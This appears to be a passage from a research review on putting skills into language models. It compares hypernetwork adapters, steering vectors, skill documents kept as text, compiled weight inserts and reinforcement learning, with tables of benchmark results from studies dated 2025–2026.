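Success also depends on the adapter's strength. On the seen games, it peaked at 74.3% with a strength of 0.6 and fell to 22.9% at 1.2, far below the unmodified model. The headline score for these games is that peak, so it may be slightly inflated. The score on the unseen games, 69.4%, is a safer guide and is close to the 70.9% reached at the best strength.

It is less clear whether the adapter encodes the procedure in the document. The second stage of training used only eight skill documents, and the main tests used the same eight, so they did not test whether the hypernetwork can handle a new one. The shopping benchmark WebShop is a better test, because the hypernetwork was not trained on examples of its tasks. The adapter raised the WebShop score from 10.3 to 23.9 out of 100, while putting the document in the prompt lowered it to 6.7. However, an adapter made from an unrelated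 document might have helped as much.

*LatentSkill* comes close to that comparison in an experiment on 31 ALFWorld games in which the player examines an object under a lamp. The model won 16 without an adapter, 21 with one made from the right document, and 19 with one made from a document about picking up objects and putting them somewhere. In the main results, the model won 24 of these games with the right adapter, so the difference of two between the documents means little. The adapters were also very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between those for different household skills and 0.91 between household and search adapters.

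### SKILL2STEER

Li and Chen tested directly whether the content of the document matters. Their method, SKILL2STEER, from November 2026, adds to the activations instead of changing the weights. They append 16 learned tokens to the skill document and run it through the frozen target model, again Qwen3 8B. The activations at those 16 positions, from every layer, go into the hypernetwork, which outputs two matrices for each layer. The target model then applies

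*h* → *h* + αB*g*(A*h*)

at the end of every layer and for every token, where *g* is a simple non-linear function. As in representation fine-tuning, the addition depends on *h*. A has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 8 columns of 4,096, so the insert for one skill contains

36 layers × 2 matrices × 8 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 numbers

LatentSkill's adapters have about 21.8 million.

The test used 3,125 questions from seven datasets. About half were *single-hop*, meaning one fact answers them, and the rest were *multi-hop*. The model had up to four steps, and at each step it could search about 21 million Wikipedia passages or give its final answer, which had to match the reference exactly.

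SKILL2STEER answered 37.9% of questions correctly, 9.8 points more than the frozen model's 28.1% and 2.3 more than LatentSkill. The frozen model's score on each dataset is identical to the baseline in *LatentSkill*. In Li and Chen's own runs without an insert, the model scored 38.5% on single-hop and 25.2% on multi-hop questions, which works out at 31.6% overall. SKILL2STEER's gain over that baseline is about six points.

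The total also depends on using the insert differently for the two kinds of question. Li and Chen left it on throughout for single-hop questions but removed it after the first step for multi-hop questions, where the score was 30.0%. Leaving it on throughout for both kinds gave 25.7% on multi-hop questions, hardly better than no insert, and 35.7% overall.

### Replacing the skill document

The single-hop questions provide the clearest test of what the insert contains, because the insert made the most difference there.

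| Insert | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| From the right skill document | 46.6% |
| From another document in the same field | 46.3% |
| From a document in a different field | 47.9% |
| Average of the inserts for nine skills | 47.1% |

Repeating the run with the right document gave 46.3%, so the small differences between the inserts do not show that the matching one works better. A statistical test also found the averaged insert equivalent to the matching one within two points. Random directions of the same size did no better than no insert.

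The nine inserts were presumably close to one another, like LatentSkill's adapters, because their average worked. Li and Chen averaged the A matrices and the B matrices separately, so multiplying the two averages mixed each skill's A with every other skill's B. If the inserts had been very different, the result would probably have been useless. When Li and Chen repeated the tests with LoRA adapters, an averaged adapter and one from a wrong document again did as well as the right one.

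Without an insert, the model wrote 2,238 characters per step on average and tried to answer before searching on 30.5% of the single-hop questions. With one, it wrote 45 characters per step and searched first on 99.9% of them. Li and Chen conclude from these figures that the inserts carry the same general habit. The habit also explains the multi-hop results, since those questions need a search first but longer reasoning afterwards. When Li and Chen removed the insert after the first step, the model went back to writing more than 2,400 characters per step.

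They describe the habit as switching on abruptly rather than growing with strength. At a quarter and half of the trained strength, the model still wrote long answers and scored 37.5% and 34.1%. At one and a half times the trained strength, it scored 22.2%. They didn't test any strengths between half and full, so the change might be gradual in that range.

These results all come from one base model and one family of tasks, where searching first helps with nearly every question, whatever the skill document recommends. Documents containing facts the model needs, such as the commands of an unfamiliar program, might matter more, but Li and Chen make no claim about those.

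### Keeping the skill as text

A skill document can also stay in the prompt, where any model can use it. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, August 2026), a model develops its own skill document through trial and error. It attempts some training tasks, records what went wrong in a permanent set of notes, and uses them to propose a change to the document. The change stays only if it improves the score on separate validation tasks.

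*Branch2Skill* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, gets more information from each training task. It has the model try several continuations from the same point in its reasoning, then uses the differences in outcome to revise the document. Both studies also gave the finished documents, unchanged, to other models. The first four rows of the table come from WikiSkill and the rest from Branch2Skill.

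| Model using the skill | Task | No skill | Skill developed on itself | Skill developed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 34.7 | 63.4 | 70.2 (Qwen-3.6-27B) |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mathematics | 33.9 | 56.7 | 73.1 (Qwen-3.5-4B) |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | Office documents | 42.1 | 53.7 | 52.9 (Qwen-3.5-4B) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Spreadsheets | 50.5 | 76.6 | 18.1 (Qwen-3.5-4B) |
| GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | 37.6 | 60.5 | 56.5 (GPT-5.4) |
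| GPT-5.5 | Spreadsheets | 41.8 | 77.5 | 73.6 (GPT-5.4) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mathematics | 14.7 | 40.3 | 36.3 (GPT-5.4) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 49.3 | 46.8 (GPT-5.4) |

In the Branch2Skill rows, a borrowed document gave a model 81% to 89% of the gain it got from its own document. However, GPT-5.5 wrote all of these documents, and the models using them are closely related. A document developed on one set of olympiad mathematics problems also gave much smaller gains on another set, only 2.8 to 3.5 points.

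The Gemini row shows that a borrowed document can do serious harm. Tang and colleagues found that the small Qwen model's spreadsheet document was full of workarounds for the model's own failures, such as writing Python one line at a time. These workarounds stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts, and extra checks used up its limited steps. The same small model wrote a document for office files that raised the larger Qwen model's score by almost 11 points but slightly lowered its own, from 30.2 to 28.5, evidently because it could not follow the procedure it had written.

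A model can also learn to write skills for other models. In *SkillMentor*, Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find another model's recurring mistakes and write documents that correct them. Its documents raised a frozen 9-billion-parameter model's score from 30.0% to 41.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that use software tools. The same frozen model scored 37.9% with documents from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no such training.

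### Turning an adapter back into a document

An adapter made from a document works with only one model, and people cannot read it. In November 2026, Swadha and colleagues tried to recover the skill document from each adapter. They attached the adapter to its base model and trained a second small adapter on top to make the combined model write out the document.

With adapters from LatentSkill's hypernetwork attached, the model's text recovered 39% to 44% of the original skill's key instructions, compared with 1.3% to 1.5% with the wrong adapter. The lower figure comes from adapters whose hypernetwork had gone through the second stage of training, on tasks. About 39% of what the model wrote had no support in the original.

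These adapters therefore contain much of their documents. This need not contradict Li and Chen's result, because an adapter can store instructions that the target model doesn't act on. Swadha and colleagues trained a model to write the document out, while Li and Chen measured whether a document's content affected how the target answered questions.

The method failed on adapters that had learned only from behaviour. Swadha and colleagues made these adapters by context distillation, with the skill document in the teacher's prompt, and the documents recovered from them contained less than 2% of the original instructions. On 323 tasks that depended on the skills, the model scored 55.5% with no skill, 68.0% with the better of two sets of adapters, and 77.0% with the original document in the prompt.

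A Claude model investigated an adapter trained on 1,477 expert games. It ran the base model with and without the adapter on ALFWorld games, looked for places where their actions differed, and wrote a skill document of up to about 800 words. Given a document from a single session, the base model won an average of 58.1% of 134 new games, compared with 25.4% without a document.

The best of these documents, selected using separate games, also worked on models that cannot use the adapter. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from 5.2% to 54.5% and Qwen3.5 4B from 2.2% to 66.4%. Part of the improvement came from teaching the models the correct command format, since both had failed mostly by giving invalid commands.

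Much of the document's content probably came from Claude rather than the adapter, since a capable model can work out how to play a household game. When Claude investigated an adapter for an unrelated task, its documents still gave 52.1%. In a longer procedure, Claude revised its document based on the games won, and the average was 65.3% with the adapter and 67.3% without any adapter.

The adapter mattered when its behaviour was impossible to guess. One adapter converted commands for Docker, a program for running software, into configuration files that followed arbitrary conventions. Documents based on that adapter led to exactly correct files 21.2% of the time, compared with 0% for documents based on a wrong adapter.

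### Where the trained adapter does better

On ALFWorld, the expert-trained adapter won 81.3% of games, more than the average for any set of skill documents. The table compares, by type of game, its results with those of the documents from the longer procedure with the adapter.

| | Pick up and place | Examine under a lamp | Clean | Heat | Cool | Place two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 50% | 6% | 16% | 39% | 19% | 24% |
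| Skill document | 84% | 64% | 69% | 75% | 54% | 35% |
| Trained adapter | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The adapter never failed at cleaning, heating or cooling, which require a long, fixed sequence of actions. Swadha and colleagues suggest that training helps most with such sequences, while a written rule is enough to remind the model to go back for a second object. Adding three complete example games to the prompt almost closed the overall gap. The score was 79.5% with the skill document and 67.9% without it.

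Adapters were also much better than written rules at making a small model follow an arbitrary habit. Swadha and colleagues trained one adapter to make the model check the player's inventory just before the winning action, and another to make it look around after first picking something up. The adapted models followed these habits in 87% and 85% of games, respectively. The base model, given a document stating the rules, followed them in 3% and 19%.

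Putting the skill document in the prompt as well as using the adapter can help if the document is short. A 148-word document raised the adapter's success rate from 81.3% to 85.8%, but an 847-word one lowered it to 71.6%, probably because the adapter was trained without such text in the prompt.

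## Why skills are harder to insert than tendencies and facts

Researchers have raised scores on skills with many kinds of insert, but few of these inserts clearly supplied a procedure that the target model lacked. An insert made from the wrong skill document sometimes helps as much as one made from the right document. Mismatched internal coordinates make it harder to move a skill between unrelated models, but they cannot be the whole problem, because skills also transfer only partly between models with a common origin. Four other explanations make predictions that can be tested:

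- Successful inserts may only elicit abilities that the target model already has. Small inserts should then recover much of a latent skill and little of a missing one.
- A fact edit has a known input and a known output to write, whereas a skill has no single pair. Insertion should then work when somebody can state the whole procedure exactly.
- A skill may need many components to work in sequence. Procedures with more dependent operations should then need changes in more layers.
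- A skill has to hold over many steps. An insert that makes occasional errors should then do well on short tasks and badly on long ones.

### Pointing to a procedure

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short", followed by "early". A language model will probably answer "late", although nobody has told it that the task is to give opposites. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single vector can replace such examples. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) describes how to build one. The researcher runs the model on many prompts with eight worked examples each, averages the output of each of 100 selected attention heads at the last token, and adds up the averages:

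*v* = sum over the selected heads of (mean output at the last token)

Adding *v* to the activations for a prompt with no examples makes the model carry out the task.

The same *v* works for every word, so the opposites themselves must come from the model rather than from *v*. The vector also does more than make certain words more likely, because a vector that only did that should still work when added near the model's last layers, where function vectors have almost no effect. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* concludes that these vectors are "references to functions". A reference can be small and still have a large effect, but only in a model that already contains the function.

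### Steering that recovers reasoning

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test, because developers usually improve it with extensive reinforcement learning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze the original weights. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, that is 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 trainable numbers. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for a correct answer in a box, and compared the result with training every weight the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set.

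| Model | Test | No training | Vectors only | All weights | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88% |
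| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92% |

The scores before training understate what some of these models could do. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, measured 51.9% on GSM8K for the same Qwen2.5 1.5B before training, using another model to judge the answers. Much of the 73-point gain in the first row therefore probably came from presenting answers in the required form. The chat version of Llama is better evidence because it could already present its answers in that form for most problems.

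Sinii and colleagues conclude that the reasoning skill was already in the models, but they rely on a "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, which is part of what the experiment was meant to test. A follow-up by the same team, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, gives more direct evidence. The team trained one vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5 Math 7B, where no later layer could process the result. This vector closed over half the gap to full training, mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. That is over a third of the benefit of full training, though adding the word can hardly have taught the model any mathematics. The effect was weaker in Llama, where the favoured word was "Step".

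Venhoff and colleagues tried to separate the ability to carry out each kind of reasoning from the ability to choose when to use it. They sorted sentences from reasoning models' written reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each category in the corresponding base model. They then ran both models together, with the base model writing the text. Whenever the reasoning model predicted a different next token, they steered the base model with the vector for the category they detected in the reasoning model's activations.

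For four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of 76% of the gain in mathematics while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. The paper reports 11% recovery for models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. That figure seems to include a fifth model that had both kinds of training, because the four trained only by imitation average about 8% in the paper's table. In controls on two of the reinforcement-learning models, using a random category cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions made the base model worse.

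Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while imitation can teach new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery after imitation could also mean their procedure failed to find the right vectors. The high recovery after reinforcement learning does not mean the skill was inserted, because the thinking model still had to run alongside the base model and choose when to apply a vector and from which category. On the two harder sets of problems, recovery for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning models was only 49% to 60%.

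UNLOCK recovered much less of the gain from mathematical training in most models, perhaps partly because they were already prompted to reason in steps. Results with trained vectors suggest that a vector's small size is not the main obstacle. Finding a good vector required reinforcement learning on the target model itself.

A direct edit to the weights can also look like a new skill when it mostly fixes a fault in how the model answers. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5 0.8B at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit worked mostly by stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44%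 to 52% with long reasoning switched off, its default setting. On a Gemma model that rarely repeats itself, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### Does reinforcement learning create skills?

If reinforcement learning only selects among existing methods, then an insert made from its weight changes may also only select among them. In *Select and Improve* (June 2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman tested the premise with arithmetic in invented symbols. Each problem assigns new symbols to the numbers 0 to 10, then lists operations to perform, with results wrapping around at 11. Some problems give the starting number and ask for the result, and others do the reverse.

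A model can work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B on 2,048 worked examples with two to five operations, using only forward working, only backward working or a mixture. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives accuracy on new problems of this longer length.

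| Method in the examples | Unknown | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Result | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Starting number | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Result | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Starting number | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Result | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Starting number | 27.1% | 94.1% |

A model that had seen only one method never learned the other, and scored close to the 9% expected from guessing on problems that suited the method it lacked. A model that had seen both learned which to use for each type of problem. Reinforcement learning also made existing methods more reliable, as the jump from 38.9% to 96.0% shows, but only when the training problems were harder than the worked examples.

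In another experiment, the model had to chain several problems together. Reinforcement learning extended this ability to longer chains if the worked examples had included chains of two. Without them it produced no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. The June study used one small model and 500 to 1,000 training steps, so it does not rule out the new abilities others have reported after much longer training. It does suggest that the vector in Parametric Skill Transfer, which comes from reinforcement learning, could improve how a target model chooses and carries out the methods it already has, without adding new ones.

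### Writing the whole procedure

ROME can make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris with one key for the subject and one value for the new fact. Nobody could write the skill of multiplying two 20-digit numbers as a list of such pairs, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ possible multiplications. But people can state the procedure, and a programmer can turn it into weights.

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable programs into small standalone transformers, intended for testing interpretability tools. The paper says that researchers will probably never compile a full language model this way. In the same year, *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (2023) attached compiled networks to a language model to handle symbolic rules. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, put three such algorithms into a language model itself, but they used training to do it.

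In *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026), Rivadeneira Quintero had a Claude agent write algorithms directly into Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. The agent added attention heads and neurons inside existing layers. A gate multiplies their output and stays at zero unless the prompt has the format of the task. The agent could run the model up to 50 times on batches of practice problems, but it never trained the model or fitted weights to the answers.

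Rivadeneira Quintero first checked whether the skills were missing by asking each model to answer directly, to reason step by step, and to reason with the algorithm written in the prompt. The table gives the best of these scores for Qwen, the inserts' average scores on new problems, and the scores of a LoRA adapter trained on 25,600 examples. It leaves out three sessions in which the agent ran out of time.

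| Skill | Best without insert | Written insert | LoRA | Layers changed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swaps among seven objects | 18.4% | 99.2% | 80.9% | 18–23 |
| Working out who is lying | 83.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 1–2 |
| Deciding whether a walk returns to its start | 80.8% | 100% | 95.1% | 7–8 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 87.2% | 100% | 99.3% | 22–26 |
| Multiplying long numbers | 0.3% | 100% | 1.3% | 10–13 |

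Tracking and multiplication are the important cases because the model had no usable form of either skill, so elicitation cannot explain these results. Guessing among seven objects gives 14.3% accuracy, and guessing a 40-digit product has a negligible chance of success. Inserts can add a missing procedure to a language model when somebody can specify that procedure completely. For multiplication and tracking, the agent's instructions included a documented design. For the walks and the true-or-false expressions, the instructions gave only what to compute, and the agent designed the circuit itself.

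*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may find a successful edit through search rather than understanding, so a separate agent checked how Rivadeneira Quintero's inserts were made. In 21 of 55 sessions, small numerical searches had set some of the constants, but none used the task answers.

The gates also limit side effects. With five inserts at once, Qwen's predictions on about a million tokens of unrelated text were identical to the unmodified model's at the same numerical precision. *WeightBench* (2026) found that language models cannot yet patch large language models without serious side effects, so adding gated parts seems safer than changing existing weights. However, 4 of 45 single inserts had measurable side effects, and in Gemma no multiplication insert worked alongside the tracking inserts. This kind of interference also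 affects fact edits.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, made the same idea less dependent on trial and error by using a compiler to add arithmetic circuits to models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each layer rescales its input by a factor that varies from token to token, so a stored 7 might reach the circuit as 0.14 or as 35. Sah therefore stores a reference value of 1 beside it. The layer rescales both values by the same factor, so the circuit can recover the original number by division (0.14 / 0.02 = 7 and 35 / 5 = 7). On arithmetic with numbers of up to six digits, the circuits raised accuracy from 15.7% to 97.1% in Granite 4.2 and from 47.3% to 99.5% in Qwen 3.5. None of 11,134 texts outside the circuits' scope activated them. Sah also reports that the circuits beat a trained LoRA adapter, but on Qwen that adapter scored below the unmodified model, so the comparison is weak evidence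 of what training can achieve.

These inserts detect a fixed format more reliably than they detect a task. An early tracking insert was exact on the original wording but scored only 25% to 31% when Rivadeneira Quintero changed the sentence structure. Later agents knew what kinds of rewording to expect, and their tracking inserts for Qwen averaged 93% to 96%. Results also depend on the hardware. On a laptop, three of Qwen's five multiplication inserts left the model's answer to a test problem unchanged.

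### How many parts a skill needs

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that a skill could depend on surprisingly few weights. They fine-tuned a model on a task, then copied a small selection of the changed weights back into the original model. Copying about 0.01% of the weights kept over 95% of the fine-tuned performance. The weights selected for different tasks barely overlapped.

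This locates the change that fine-tuning made, which may be much smaller than the set of components the skill uses. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* supports this reading, because a trained vector at almost any single layer improved mathematical reasoning. If the model already has the components of a skill, one small change can be enough to bring them into use.

Inserting a skill the model lacks also requires inserting the components that carry it out. In Rivadeneira Quintero's inserts, working out who is lying took only one or two layers in Qwen, because the answer depends on whether the number of lies is even, and the model can count them all at once. Tracking swaps took 18 to 23 layers, because each swap depends on the ones before it and the circuit has to compute the result in stages. Nested true-or-false expressions took even more.

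This fits the prediction that sequential procedures need more components, but the agent may have used more layers than necessary, so the result does not establish the minimum. All of these tasks except arithmetic also required the model to answer in a single pass. A model that writes down intermediate results can reuse the same layers for each step, so it needs less depth, but it has to get every written step right.

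### Getting every step right

A skill may require many correct steps in a row, which makes it harder to insert than a tendency or a fact. A model that hedges in 95% of its answers is still cautious, and a fact edit needs only one correct answer at a time, but a 50-step task may fail if any step goes wrong. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*⁵⁰. That is about 61% when *p* = 0.99 and 8% when *p* = 0.95. Reaching 95% requires *p* to be about 0.999.

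Steps are rarely independent. A model that gets 99% of steps right on average could succeed at anywhere from 50% to 99% of 50-step tasks. The success rate is 50% if each failed task contains exactly one error, and 99% if the model gets every step wrong in 1% of tasks and makes no errors in the rest, for instance because it misunderstands one unusual request. Models can also recover from mistakes they notice, but building on a mistake leads to more errors.

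Reliability can also fall as a task gets longer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' backward-working model found the starting number in nearly every problem with two to five operations. If it solved 99% of those and each operation stayed equally reliable, it should have solved about 98% of problems with six to nine operations. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 38.9%. It had learned the method but could not yet apply it reliably to problems longer than its examples.

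Rivadeneira Quintero found the same weakness when training an adapter to add. The adapter was trained on problems of up to 12 digits and scored 91.5% at those lengths, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and 0% at 21 to 30. The inserts that the agent wrote scored 100% at every length up to 30 digits, although the agent had also run the model only on problems of up to 12 digits. These inserts can still fail when a carry has to pass through a long run of columns, as in 123,456,789 + 876,543,211. Random test problems almost never contain such a carry.

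Trained inserts can sometimes handle long tasks. Swadha and colleagues' adapter, for example, handled fixed household routines that its training covered. Having many steps therefore makes a skill harder to insert mainly when the task is longer or less predictable than the training examples.

### Skills that nobody can write down

Compiled inserts overcome most of these difficulties for arithmetic because people know exactly how to do it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without a known procedure. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write all the weights of small networks in a single reply, without tools or training.

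Astra's three networks for the computer game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307. Two other runs of AI models were given the weights of one of these networks and translated it into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra designs a program first and then converts it into weights.

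No such program exists for recognising handwritten digits. Astra's networks identified 49.6% of the digits. A simple method that compares each image with the average image of each digit identified 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design identified 96.7%. Astra's networks did well on 0 and 1 but recognised only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Astra had no images to work from and might do better with some, but using them to adjust the weights would be a form of training.

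An agent writing weights needs rules for the skill it is inserting, and many useful skills are hard to state as rules. People can usually read handwriting, tell whether an error message from a booking system means "try again" or "give up", and judge which approach to a mathematics problem looks promising, but they could not list rules that cover every case, as they could for multiplication. Training can still produce such skills because it needs only examples or a way to score attempts.

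A developer could insert only the part of a skill that has a known procedure and leave the rest to the model. For math word problems, the benefit may be small. Rivadeneira Quintero gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a perfect external calculator for addition and subtraction and tested it on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Its score rose only from 23.5% to 28.25%, and to 32.0% when the calculator handled all four operations. The model evidently made most of its errors in deciding what to calculate.

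The model must also be able to use the inserted part's output. Granite normally represents up to three digits as one token. When an early version of Sah's circuit wrote each digit as a separate token, Granite's score on 60 GSM8K problems fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. In 18 of the 19 problems it newly got wrong, the circuit had calculated correctly, but Granite misread the digits or lost track of its reasoning.
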